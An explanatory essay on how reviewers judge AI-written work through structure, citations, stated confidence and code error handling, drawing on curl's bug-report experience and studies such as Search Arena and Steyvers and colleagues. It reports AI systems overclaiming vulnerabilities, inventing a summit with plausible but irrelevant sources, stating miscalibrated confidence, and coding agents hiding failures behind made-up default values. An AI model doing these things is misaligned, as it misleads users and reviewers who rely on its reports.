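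Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop has not been a problem since March. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the project was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities. He says this confirmation rate matches or exceeds that of 2024, but his December 2024 message put valid reports at only about 7%, so the two figures may not count the same thing. He also says he can tell from the wording and level of detail that almost every report now involves AI. The project had removed the reward around the same time as the tools improved. Both are likely causes of the change, but the figures can't separate their effects.

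In 2025, an AI-written look was a useful warning that a vulnerability report might be false. In lens-model terms, this cue lost most of its validity within a few months. By April 2026 nearly all reports looked that way, including those describing real vulnerabilities, so a maintainer who rejected reports for having too many bullet points would have rejected valid ones.

The content improved more than the labels did. In one batch of 45 AI findings from 2026, the project confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The remaining one was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg thought these reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes another AI-written report that listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities", which amused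 Stenberg because the AI had confirmed them itself.

By June 2026, the difficulty was the number of real flaws. In *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Daniel counted eighteen vulnerabilities to be announced with the next release, up from thirteen a week earlier, and he expected no slowdown.

### When tidy text counts against its author

Readers of scientific texts use signs much like those on Stenberg's slides. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that people who suspected AI help mentioned bullet lists, punctuation, and a narrow range of words and sentence lengths. If readers also think less of AI-written text, someone who organises a report neatly may get less credit for it.

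Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence for the second half of that argument in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. They showed online workers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or a small Llama model, and asked which was better. The texts rephrased an encyclopaedia paragraph, summarised a news article or argued for an opinion. Some workers saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels swapped. The workers made 16,200 judgements in total.

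| Task | Chose the human text, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

People slightly preferred the AI text when neither text was labelled, but when labels were added they preferred whichever text was marked "Human". Swapping the labels reduced preference for the same human texts by 32 to 37 percentage points. When Zhu and colleagues asked workers to guess which unlabelled text was human, the workers were right about half the time on rephrasing and persuasion, and 57% of the time on summaries.

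Other researchers have found that people are similarly poor at detecting AI writing. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran six experiments in which over 4,600 participants read personal profiles for job searches, holiday rentals and dating. The participants could not reliably distinguish AI-written profiles from human ones, as *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) recounts. They relied on intuitive rules that don't work. For example, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) notes that they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, but language models write "I" and "my" too. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch's group, people had written all the profiles, and readers trusted the hosts less when a label said they had used an AI writing assistant.

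Expertise doesn't seem to fix this. Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with machine learning backgrounds to judge research paper abstracts. Some were written by the papers' authors, some by a small Llama model, and some by the authors and then edited by the model. Participants were confident in their guesses about authorship but couldn't reliably tell the three kinds apart. They rated the edited abstracts highest, but their beliefs about authorship also affected their ratings, and they preferred abstracts they thought people had written. When participants had to guess who wrote an abstract, their opinion of it could also have affected their guess, since a reader who dislikes an abstract may decide that a machine wrote it.

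In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with the same chatbot and warned some of them that software would scan the result for AI. Judges then picked the "human" piece from pairs that each included one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer. They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time, slightly more often than chance, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature he measured. He treats the 1,999 choices as independent, but they concern only 41 pieces, and a few that happened to sound human could have produced this result.

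Readers' penalty for text that merely looks AI-generated is much less certain than their penalty for text labelled "AI". Zhu and colleagues varied the label but not the formatting. To show that bullet points lower ratings by making readers suspect AI, an experiment would have to vary the bullet points and measure both suspicion and ratings.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Joos and colleagues, who showed 214 people LinkedIn posts without telling them that AI had rewritten some. In the researchers' preliminary tests, AI rewriting had mostly made such posts longer and added punctuation and paragraphs. Participants identified the rewritten posts with 49% accuracy, and on average the rewriting had no detectable effect on their trust in a post. More detailed rewriting prompts made the AI's involvement easier to detect but also raised trust. One of these prompts told the model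 to add an idea that was not in the original, and readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy. For unlabelled posts of this kind, polish therefore seems to have raised trust by more than suspicion of AI lowered it.

One reviewer can still make both errors. Without checking anything in the neat report, she may trust it when she isn't thinking about who wrote it, and distrust it when someone mentions that it came from a model.

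### Using structure to check

Structure is more useful for finding information than for judging quality. At 250 words a minute, the manager would need eight of her ten minutes to read the 2,000-word answer about the monitor. If the approval time has its own heading, she can find it in a few seconds and spend most of the ten minutes on the regulator's website. What she learns there enters the lens model equation through $C$, so it helps her even if headings have no validity as a sign of quality.

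Headings also make some gaps easier to spot. By comparing them with her own list of four questions, she can quickly see that no heading mentions the pharmacy chain. She still has to read the sections whose headings match her questions, since one called "Approval" may contain only advice to comply with local rules.

When reasoning is split into separate steps, readers can check them one at a time. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, people located 95.5% of the planted errors in plain step-by-step solutions and 60.0% in direct answers. Part of that gap comes from the task, which asked for the number of the faulty step and so favored solutions with clear steps. Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning from the conclusion more clearly so that readers notice when the two don't match, but they have not tested this.

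Clear presentation also has some value, because reviewers can give more attention to whether a text is right when it is easier to follow. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* tended to find the AI-improved versions of scientific texts clearer than the originals, though they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases.

Even formatting meant to help people check answers can increase their trust in wrong ones. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts in the question that support its answer, so that users can see where to look. In the human study, highlighting could raise people's confidence in the model's answers, including incorrect ones. Reviewers still have to read the highlighted facts and decide whether the answer follows from them.

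## Citations and references

Unlike a heading or a bold phrase, a citation gives the reader a way to check the text. The manager can look up a reference and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Usually she only notices that the reference is there, which is much weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

### Four properties of a useful reference

A report on the blood-pressure monitor might include the sentence "Approval takes five months [7]." The reference is useful only if the report names a source for it, and that source exists, supports the sentence, and is reliable.

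| Property | How the example can fail | How a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Named | The figure comes from the regulator's website, but the sentence has no reference | Look at the sentence |
| Exists | Reference 7 is a handbook that the regulator never published | Search for the title |
| Supports the sentence | Reference 7 is the regulator's real page, but the five months on it apply to heart implants | Open the page and find the passage |
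| Reliable | Reference 7 is an anonymous blog post that does give five months for monitors, without saying where the figure comes from | Find out who wrote it and how they would know |

An invented source can't support a claim or be reliable, so the second failure also involves the third and fourth. The other three can each happen alone. In all four cases, the reviewer has no grounds for the claim yet, but it may still be true. For example, approval might really take five months.

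A glance at a reference list shows only that the author named some sources. Checking anything more takes longer, but it matters for AI output. Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which found that 45% of AI answers had at least one significant problem and that sourcing errors made up a large part of the total.

### What voters on Search Arena preferred

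Search Arena provides the largest test of whether readers notice if a citation supports its sentence. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries, and about half of the conversations included a vote. Voting worked much as it did on Chatbot Arena, but the answers had clickable citations in the text and an expandable list of links. Users could vote at any time for either answer, for a tie or for "both are bad".

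Miroyan and colleagues first counted citations. The coefficient for citation count was 0.209, so between two equally strong models, an answer whose count was one unit higher won about 55% of the time. The association was strongest for requests for analysis. It was not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because a user can test a suggested fix.

They then took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of question and downloaded the cited pages, over 20,000 in all. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into pairs of one claim and one link, compared each claim with the text of the linked page, and labelled the pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. For the claim about five months, a page that gives five months for monitors would be supporting, a page about exporting furniture irrelevant, and a page that gives nine months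 contradicting. Human experts checked some of the labels. The researchers then counted the pairs with each label in every answer and added the three counts to the Bradley-Terry model.

The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. One extra unit of either raises an answer's chance of beating an equally strong model's answer to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting from irrelevant citations and may be responding simply to a citation being there.

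The result suggests that voters did not routinely open the links and mark answers down for bad ones. But it doesn't show that an irrelevant citation wins as many votes as a supporting one because, as with length, one unit may represent a different number of citations for each type.

Irrelevant citations could also be a by-product of something voters had good reason to like. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large search context and 57.6% with a medium one, and models with a larger context also cited more sources. Drawing on more pages may improve an answer while also adding irrelevant citations to it. Longer answers also have room for more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, and the researchers describe adding only the three citation counts to their statistical model, not length.

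When the researchers looked at examples of "irrelevant" citations, they found some sources that were loosely related to the claim, and some claims that departed slightly from what the source said. A voter who clicked on such a link could see the right topic and accept the citation.

The lack of a measured effect for contradicting citations is weaker evidence, because voters may have ignored contradictions or the 800 conversations may have contained too few of them to measure an effect. The analysis also can't show whether voters notice invented pages, because the researchers dropped cases where they could not retrieve the cited page.

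Voters did seem to respond to the kind of source. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better (coefficients of 0.06 to 0.07), and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.07). This need not mean that voters misjudge reliability. In one example, a user asked about sports news, and an answer citing a news outlet with more recent information beat one citing Wikipedia.

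### Why researchers' votes looked different

On SciArena, where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting citations had one of −0.154. The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). They conclude that their voters clearly prefer relevant, correctly attributed citations.

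Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a specialist may know without opening a cited paper that it is about something else. Familiarity with the particular literature seems more likely to help than general research experience, which is probably not enough, as Goldberg and colleagues' trial with padded reviews suggests. SciArena's voters probably had that familiarity for many of the questions they asked.

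The kind of question may matter as much. Most SciArena questions ask for an explanation of a concept, the state of the art or the open challenges in a field. In a summary of the literature, the cited papers are part of the answer, so a paper that doesn't fit is a mistake in the answer. Someone on Search Arena who wants a laptop recommendation may not care which page the battery life came from. This explanation is more plausible because the citation effect on Search Arena also varied with the kind of question.

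SciArena's researchers may also have spent longer on each vote, which would give them more chance to open the sources. Neither analysis includes how long voters took or whether they clicked on anything.

The two teams also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues used the model o4-mini to label the citations, and they put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one class. The combined coefficient would still be negative if contradicting citations lost an answer many votes and irrelevant ones lost it none. Both models on SciArena also worked from the same passages, so neither could pick up irrelevant citations by searching more widely. A citation that doesn't fit is therefore more likely on that site to mean that the model misread a paper.

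This last point weakens the claim that researchers checked citations at all. A model that misreads a paper will often write a worse paragraph about it, and a researcher could reject the paragraph without looking at the reference. Expertise probably explains some of the gap between the sites, but the sites differ in all these respects at once, so the two coefficients can't show how much. A better test would replace a random half of a single answer's supporting links with irrelevant ones and measure how each group's votes change.

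### More sources or more citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. They separated the number of citations in an answer from their diversity, which they measured as

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of different sources and $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites eight sources once each has a diversity of 3. An answer that cites two sources four times each also has eight citations, but its diversity is 1.

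An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity went with a 1.8-percentage-point rise in the chance of winning, though the confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.5. The same increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point fall (confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). Hou and colleagues summarise this as a preference for more diverse but fewer citations.

The analysis estimates the effect of extra citations while diversity stays the same. For example, if an answer that cites eight sources once each cites them all twice instead, its citations rise to sixteen but its diversity is still 3. The fall is therefore mostly due to repeated citations of the same sources. Citing a new source usually raises both numbers, and the net effect could go either way, so the analysis doesn't show that researchers dislike long reference lists.

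This also helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations on the same site. They reported no separate term for diversity, so their count mixes new sources with repeated ones. Similarly, length had no reliable effect on the SciArena votes once Hou and colleagues included a measure of how much of each answer's content was missing from the other answer. Some of SciArena's length coefficient may therefore have reflected content, although the two teams did not analyse exactly the same set of votes.

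The same researchers analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of research questions for which 31 PhD-level annotators judged answers from two models. Diversity again helped (11.7 points) and more citations again hurt (6.5 points). In some answers, the citation numbers in the text did not match the reference list. For example, a sentence might cite [9] when the list ended at 8. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point fall in the chance of winning. The size of the fall is uncertain with so few comparisons (3.2 to 17.0 points), but the direction makes sense because a reader can see this fault without opening a source.

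Neither of these analyses measured whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, so they can't settle the disagreement between Search Arena and SciArena. But they show that how readers respond to extra citations depends on whether those citations are new sources, repeats or broken entries.

### Three evaluators and their reasons

Votes don't show why someone preferred an answer. Oliveira and colleagues asked for reasons as well as scores. Three evaluators, all academic researchers in communication technology and related fields, judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds of ten, seven and six questions. Two analysts judged the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments.

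In the second round, on everyday problems such as delayed buses, the evaluators paid more attention to references but had no consistent way of judging them. They sometimes rated an answer as less credible when it had few references, and tended to be more satisfied when it had many. They sometimes gave good ratings even when the sources were poor or the links did not work. Oliveira and colleagues report that, across the study, the evaluators tended to treat the density of an answer and the number of its references as signs of quality.

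The third round used questions about things that did not exist. One was about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025. Gemini described the summit, listed its outcomes and cited credible sources. The sources were about topics that such a summit might have covered, but none was about the summit itself. A reviewer who checked only that the sources existed and were reputable would have accepted them all.

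The study had three evaluators, all from one institution, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. The evaluators also belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the experiment, which makes their oversights more striking but also makes them an unusual group. No one rated the same answer with and without its references, so the study can't separate the effect of references from that of length and detail. A mistake in copying the citations into the evaluation forms also forced the team to drop the citation ratings from the first round. Both evaluators and analysts reported being overloaded, which may have led them to judge quickly. The study is useful mainly as a close description of how a careful person can end up counting references.

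### Catching invented references before delivery

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that included invented references. Oliveira and colleagues mention it as a case of people using fabricated content without checking it rigorously. According to the headline of the Fortune article they cite, the welfare report cost $290,000 and came under scrutiny after a researcher flagged the errors.

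Whoever put the invented references into the draft could have caught them earlier, as could whoever reviewed the report at Deloitte or received it for the government. None of these people would have needed expertise in welfare policy, because they could have searched for the title and author given in each reference. The best time to check was before delivery, when Deloitte could still have identified the claims that relied on invented references and either found real sources for those claims or removed them.

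Checking that thirty references exist takes half an hour at one minute each. That is not long to spend on an expensive report, but the manager has only ten minutes. If she checks five at random and three of the thirty are invented, she has a 43% chance of finding at least one. If ten are invented, her chance is 89%. A small sample will therefore usually expose a largely fabricated list, but it will often miss a few invented references in an otherwise sound one.

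The sources for the Brussels summit would have passed even a complete check of this kind. To catch that error, someone had to open a source and look for the event.

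## Caveats and expressed confidence

A caveat is a statement that limits a claim or expresses doubt about it. For example, adding "None of these pages mentions the summit itself" to the answer about the Brussels summit could have spared readers the work of opening its sources. Readers may take a caveat as a sign of honesty because it admits a weakness, but a model can write one as easily as it writes a heading.

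### Three ways to express doubt

Suppose the report on the blood-pressure monitor states that approval takes five months. It could qualify that claim in three ways.

| Type | What the report adds | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Specific caveat | "The five months applies to monitors without a phone app. Yours has one, so the regulator may put it in a class with a longer wait. Its classification desk can tell you." | Call the desk before she fixes a launch date |
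| General disclaimer | "Approval times may vary, and this report may contain errors. Please consult a professional." | Nothing that she couldn't have done without it |
| Calibrated confidence | "There is a 70% chance that approval takes five months or less." | Weigh a decision that depends on the date |

A specific caveat identifies the doubtful claim, the reason for doubt and a way to settle it. A general disclaimer doesn't help readers decide which claims to check, because it could apply to any sentence in a report, right or wrong.

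A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims it marks "70%" are true. Suppose booking a warehouse now saves a manager €10,000 if approval comes in time and wastes €20,000 if it doesn't. Booking gains her €1,000 on average if the true probability is 70%, but loses her €2,000 if it is 60%. If she relied on a model that writes "70%" on claims that are true 60% of the time, she would therefore book the warehouse at an average loss. She couldn't detect the error from one report, because the approval could come in time or late at either probability.

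### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared what readers believe about a language model's answer with the model's confidence in it. They defined model confidence as how likely the chosen answer was relative to the alternatives, and calculated it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

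The researchers then asked whether the model's confidence and the reader's confidence each matched how often the answers were right, and whether each was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A made-up example with four answers shows the difference between these two measures.

| Answer | Correct? | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| B | Yes | 50% | 90% |
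| C | No | 60% | 85% |
| D | No | 10% | 85% |

Half the answers are right. The model's confidence averages 50%, which is correct, while the reader's averages 85%, which is 35 points too high. That difference is the calibration gap. With more answers, researchers usually sort them into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m \rvert$$

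Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence, and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that are right. The figures of 0 and 35 points come from putting all four answers in one bin.

To measure the discrimination gap, researchers pair each right answer with each wrong one, which gives four pairs in this example. The score, called the AUC, is the share of pairs in which confidence is higher for the right answer. The model scores 0.75 (three of four pairs) and the reader scores 0.5 (two of four), which is no better than guessing.

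The reader could close the calibration gap by subtracting 35 points from every estimate, but she still couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A general disclaimer could at best lower her estimates in the same way. To tell right from wrong answers more reliably, she needs information that differs from one answer to the next.

### What changed readers' confidence

The study had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

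In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for the three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence.

The size of the overestimate depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected the models to do as well as they usually do on easier questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions less easily explains why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a reader who expects too much of a model can still notice which answers are weaker.

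In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations with three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"), each at three lengths. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for the short ones. The shortest version, at about nine words, included the answer and the level of confidence but no reasons.

The researchers spread these nine versions evenly over the questions, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Participants didn't know this, and their confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure" and with the length of the explanation. The long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the nine-word versions). Goldberg and colleagues had found that useless repetition improves ratings of peer reviews. Here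 the extra words gave the model's actual reasons, but they still raised confidence without making it more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, though, and experts might have found the reasons more useful.

The explanations also show that a specific caveat can be worthless. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered velocity. When the researchers prompted it to say that it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The caveat identified a claim and gave a reason to doubt it, but the model produced that reason only because it had been told to express doubt.

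Steyvers and colleagues then used existing data to simulate a model whose wording followed its confidence. They kept only the estimates from cases where the two matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence, and both gaps narrowed. The researchers' university announced that uncertainty phrasing can help users better gauge accuracy (UC Irvine, 2025). That is a fair summary, but no participant used a model whose wording was consistently reliable. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more.

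Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not their answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with, whereas the manager can call the regulator.

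### Errors in assertive answers

If "I am sure" makes readers more confident in an answer, it may also make them less likely to find its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this with five models from 2023, including Llama 2 and two versions of Cohere's Command. They gave the models hidden instructions about tone, including one to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and one to answer authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully marked a subset to estimate the true error rate.

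| Tone | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, crowdworkers marked fewer errors as the tone of the answers became more assertive, while the researchers found more. Crowdworkers also marked fewer answers as misrepresenting the request (8.5%, 5.0% and 2.6% as assertiveness increased), although the researchers found the most such cases in the assertive answers. These figures come from the paper's full results and exclude refusals.

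The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. That suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair, so most of them probably judged many facts by how the answer sounded.

The evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. Changing the tone also changed the content, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. The researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error. If these were spread evenly over the five instructions they tested (two concerned the complexity of the language), each percentage in the right-hand column is based on about 60 answers, and two or three answers could account for the difference between 20.3% and 24.6%. The researchers also describe their own ratings as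 not strictly unbiased. However, the pattern fits the results of Steyvers and colleagues, who varied the stated confidence while keeping the chosen answer the same.

Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. They note that the causation could run in either direction, since better answers may sound more assertive.

### Confidence that nobody expressed

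People may also think an AI is confident when it has given no sign of confidence. Colombatto and Fleming tested this in seven experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026). Participants watched a human or an artificial agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100.

The task in the first experiment was to choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants rated a "robot" at 54.2 and "another person" at 45.7, although the same procedure generated both sets of choices. The difference was about 12 points when both behaved more like a machine, with fast and regular responses, and about 9 when the researchers replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" and removed the pictures.

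The fourth experiment is the closest to asking a chatbot a question. Participants watched choices about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. People had made all of these choices, but the researchers randomly presented half as an algorithm's. Participants rated the algorithm at 63.2 and the person at 59.1, a smaller difference but in the same direction. In another experiment, which used the images again, participants were more willing to change their own choice after advice from an algorithm than from a person.

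There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute confidence to whoever they expect to be good at the task. To test this, they first showed participants one algorithm that got 79% of its choices right and another that got 54%. Participants then watched both perform equally well, but still rated the first as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). So beliefs about accuracy cause at least part of the effect.

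None of these agents wrote anything, so the experiments can't show how the effect combines with wording, but they suggest that readers won't treat the absence of caveats as neutral. If the manager expects the model to be good at looking up regulations, she may think it is more sure of the five months than a colleague who wrote the same sentence.

### When a model states its own confidence

Having a model state how confident it is helps people judge its output only if those statements are roughly calibrated, and the models tested so far have mostly been overconfident.

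In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five models newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20% (o1) to 60% (GPT-3.5). People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

When the better models stated 100% confidence, they were right about 80% to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. If that relation is linear, answers given with 90% confidence were right only about 55% to 61% of the time. Stated confidence is therefore useful to readers who know this relation, but badly misleading if taken at face value.

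Sun and colleagues tested how people use a model's stated confidence. Participants answered a question, saw the model's answer with or without its uncalibrated confidence, and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer made them more accurate, but their overconfidence rose by 4.2 percentage points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the stated confidence. Adding the stated confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy further.

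Models have also expressed doubt so rarely that its absence is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites a test in which ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, 64% of the unhedged answers would have been wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes another study, in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

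Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which both people and four language models overestimated how well they would do on tasks such as trivia questions. When the researchers asked afterwards how well they had done, only the people adjusted their estimates.

All these results concern particular models, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

### Do caveats make an output seem competent?

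In the evidence so far, caveats seem to lower people's opinion of an answer, although some people suspect that they are decoration that makes a report look careful, as headings and citations do. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence in an answer, and crowdworkers gave the cautious answers in Hosking and colleagues' study the lowest quality ratings.

But in both studies the doubt covered the whole answer. A participant who read "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" had no other claim to trust, and Hosking and colleagues had told the models to write as if they didn't know the topic. A report with a limitations section may contain forty claims, with caveats about only two. The manager could trust those two less and the other thirty-eight more, because she thinks an author who admits two weaknesses would have admitted any others.

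Caveats on a few claims could increase a reader's trust in a whole report, even if they raise her confidence in each of the other claims only slightly. For example, if caveats lower her confidence in two claims by 25 points each and raise it in the other thirty-eight by 2 points each, her total confidence rises by 26 points, even if nobody checked those thirty-eight claims.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to measuring both effects, since it reports separately how often people accepted an AI's hedged and unhedged turns in a shared task. When the researchers hedged all the incorrect turns and no others, acceptance of the incorrect turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct turns went from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be chance. So the hedges helped people reject errors, and there was no sign that they made people more likely to accept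 the correct turns.

The researchers knew which turns were wrong, but in practice a model's errors have to be estimated. When they placed hedges using a measure of the model's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of these errors fell less, from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of correct turns that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. This rise would fit with people taking the lack of a hedge as reassurance, but the differences between this condition and the one without hedges were not statistically reliable.

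General disclaimers seem to have little effect on trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that they did not substantially reduce trust in AI-generated information, and that people used to AI products may treat a repeated warning at the top of the page as background text. Some participants took the disclaimers as signs of honesty or self-awareness. One said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This fits the suspicion that caveats can raise trust, but a few comments can't show how common the reaction is. Earlier results were also mixed. According to *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), some studies found disclaimers made users more cautious, while others found experienced users were often unmoved.

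No known experiment on AI-written reports separates trust in the qualified claim from trust in the author. Researchers could compare versions of the same report with no caveat, a general disclaimer, a relevant specific caveat and an irrelevant one, and have readers rate the qualified claim, the other claims and the author separately. They would also need to plant a few errors among the unqualified claims and count how many of those errors readers find, because a caveat that increases trust in the author does the most harm if it stops readers from checking the other claims.

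## Defensive fallbacks in AI-written code

A defensive fallback is code that substitutes a default value or simpler method when a step fails, instead of reporting the failure. AI coding agents, which write and change code with little supervision, sometimes write programs that carry on with a made-up value when they can't find the real one. This can look like careful error handling, so a reviewer may count it in the code's favour.

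### How a program reports a failure

Programs consist largely of functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job and return a result. The code that runs a function and receives its result is the function's caller. In a web shop, for example, the checkout page might call a function that looks up a price, and that function might call another that queries the database.

A function that can't do its job usually raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal order of work. The function stops without returning a result, and the exception passes to the code that called it, then to that code's caller, and so on until something handles it. If nothing does, the program stops with an error message.

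Programmers can handle exceptions by putting risky steps in a "try" block, followed by an "except" block (in Java, a "catch" block) with instructions to follow if one of those steps fails. The program might try again, or show the customer a helpful message. This is a normal part of good code. *CatchAll* (2026), which presents a tool for writing such blocks, argues that they help a program recover safely when they name specific exceptions and give instructions for handling each.

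### A price of zero

Suppose the company sells its blood-pressure monitor online for €49, and an AI agent writes this function for the shop in Python:

```python
1  def get_price(product_id):
2      try:
3          row = db.query_one("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
4          return row["price"]
5      except Exception as err:
6          log.warning("Price lookup failed, using 0: %s", err)
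7          return 0
```

Line 1 defines a function that takes a product's number. Line 2 opens the try block. Line 3 looks up the product's row in the database's "products" table, and line 4 returns the price from that row. If either step fails, the program jumps to line 5, which catches every kind of exception. Line 6 writes a note in the log, a file that programmers can consult later, and line 7 returns 0 as the price.

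Now suppose the agent got the table's name wrong, and the real one is "catalogue". Every query fails, so every product costs nothing.

A reviewer who reads the function sees that it handles the failure and records it. All seven lines look correct unless she considers what the checkout page will do with a price of 0.

The shop's automated tests may not reveal the mistake either. One test places an order and passes because the order goes through, even though the price is €0. Another replaces the database with a stand-in that always returns €49, a common way to make tests fast, so it passes without running lines 5 to 7. Only a test that compared the price with the one in the real database would fail.

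The customer pays only postage for a €49 monitor. The log fills with warnings, but the company may not find out until somebody reads them or adds up the week's sales.

Here is a version that reports the failure:

```python
def get_price(product_id):
    row = db.query_one("SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", product_id)
    if row is None:
        raise PriceNotFound(product_id)
    return row["price"]
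```

It has no try block. If the query fails, the exception from the database passes straight to the caller. If the query works but the product isn't in the table, the function raises an exception that says so. The checkout page is the right place to deal with both, because it can refuse the order:

```python
try:
    price = get_price(product_id)
except (DatabaseError, PriceNotFound) as err:
    alert_staff(err)
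    return show_message("We can't take orders for this product right now.")
```

| What goes wrong | With the fallback | With the rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| The table's name is wrong | The order test passes, and everything costs €0 | The order test fails before release |
| The database is down for two minutes | Customers can order at €0 | Customers see the message, and staff get an alert |
| The product isn't in the table | It costs €0 | Customers see the message, and staff get an alert |

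The rewritten code loses some sales during an outage, which is presumably why someone might prefer the fallback. But with the fallback, customers get the goods for free, so those sales are still lost.

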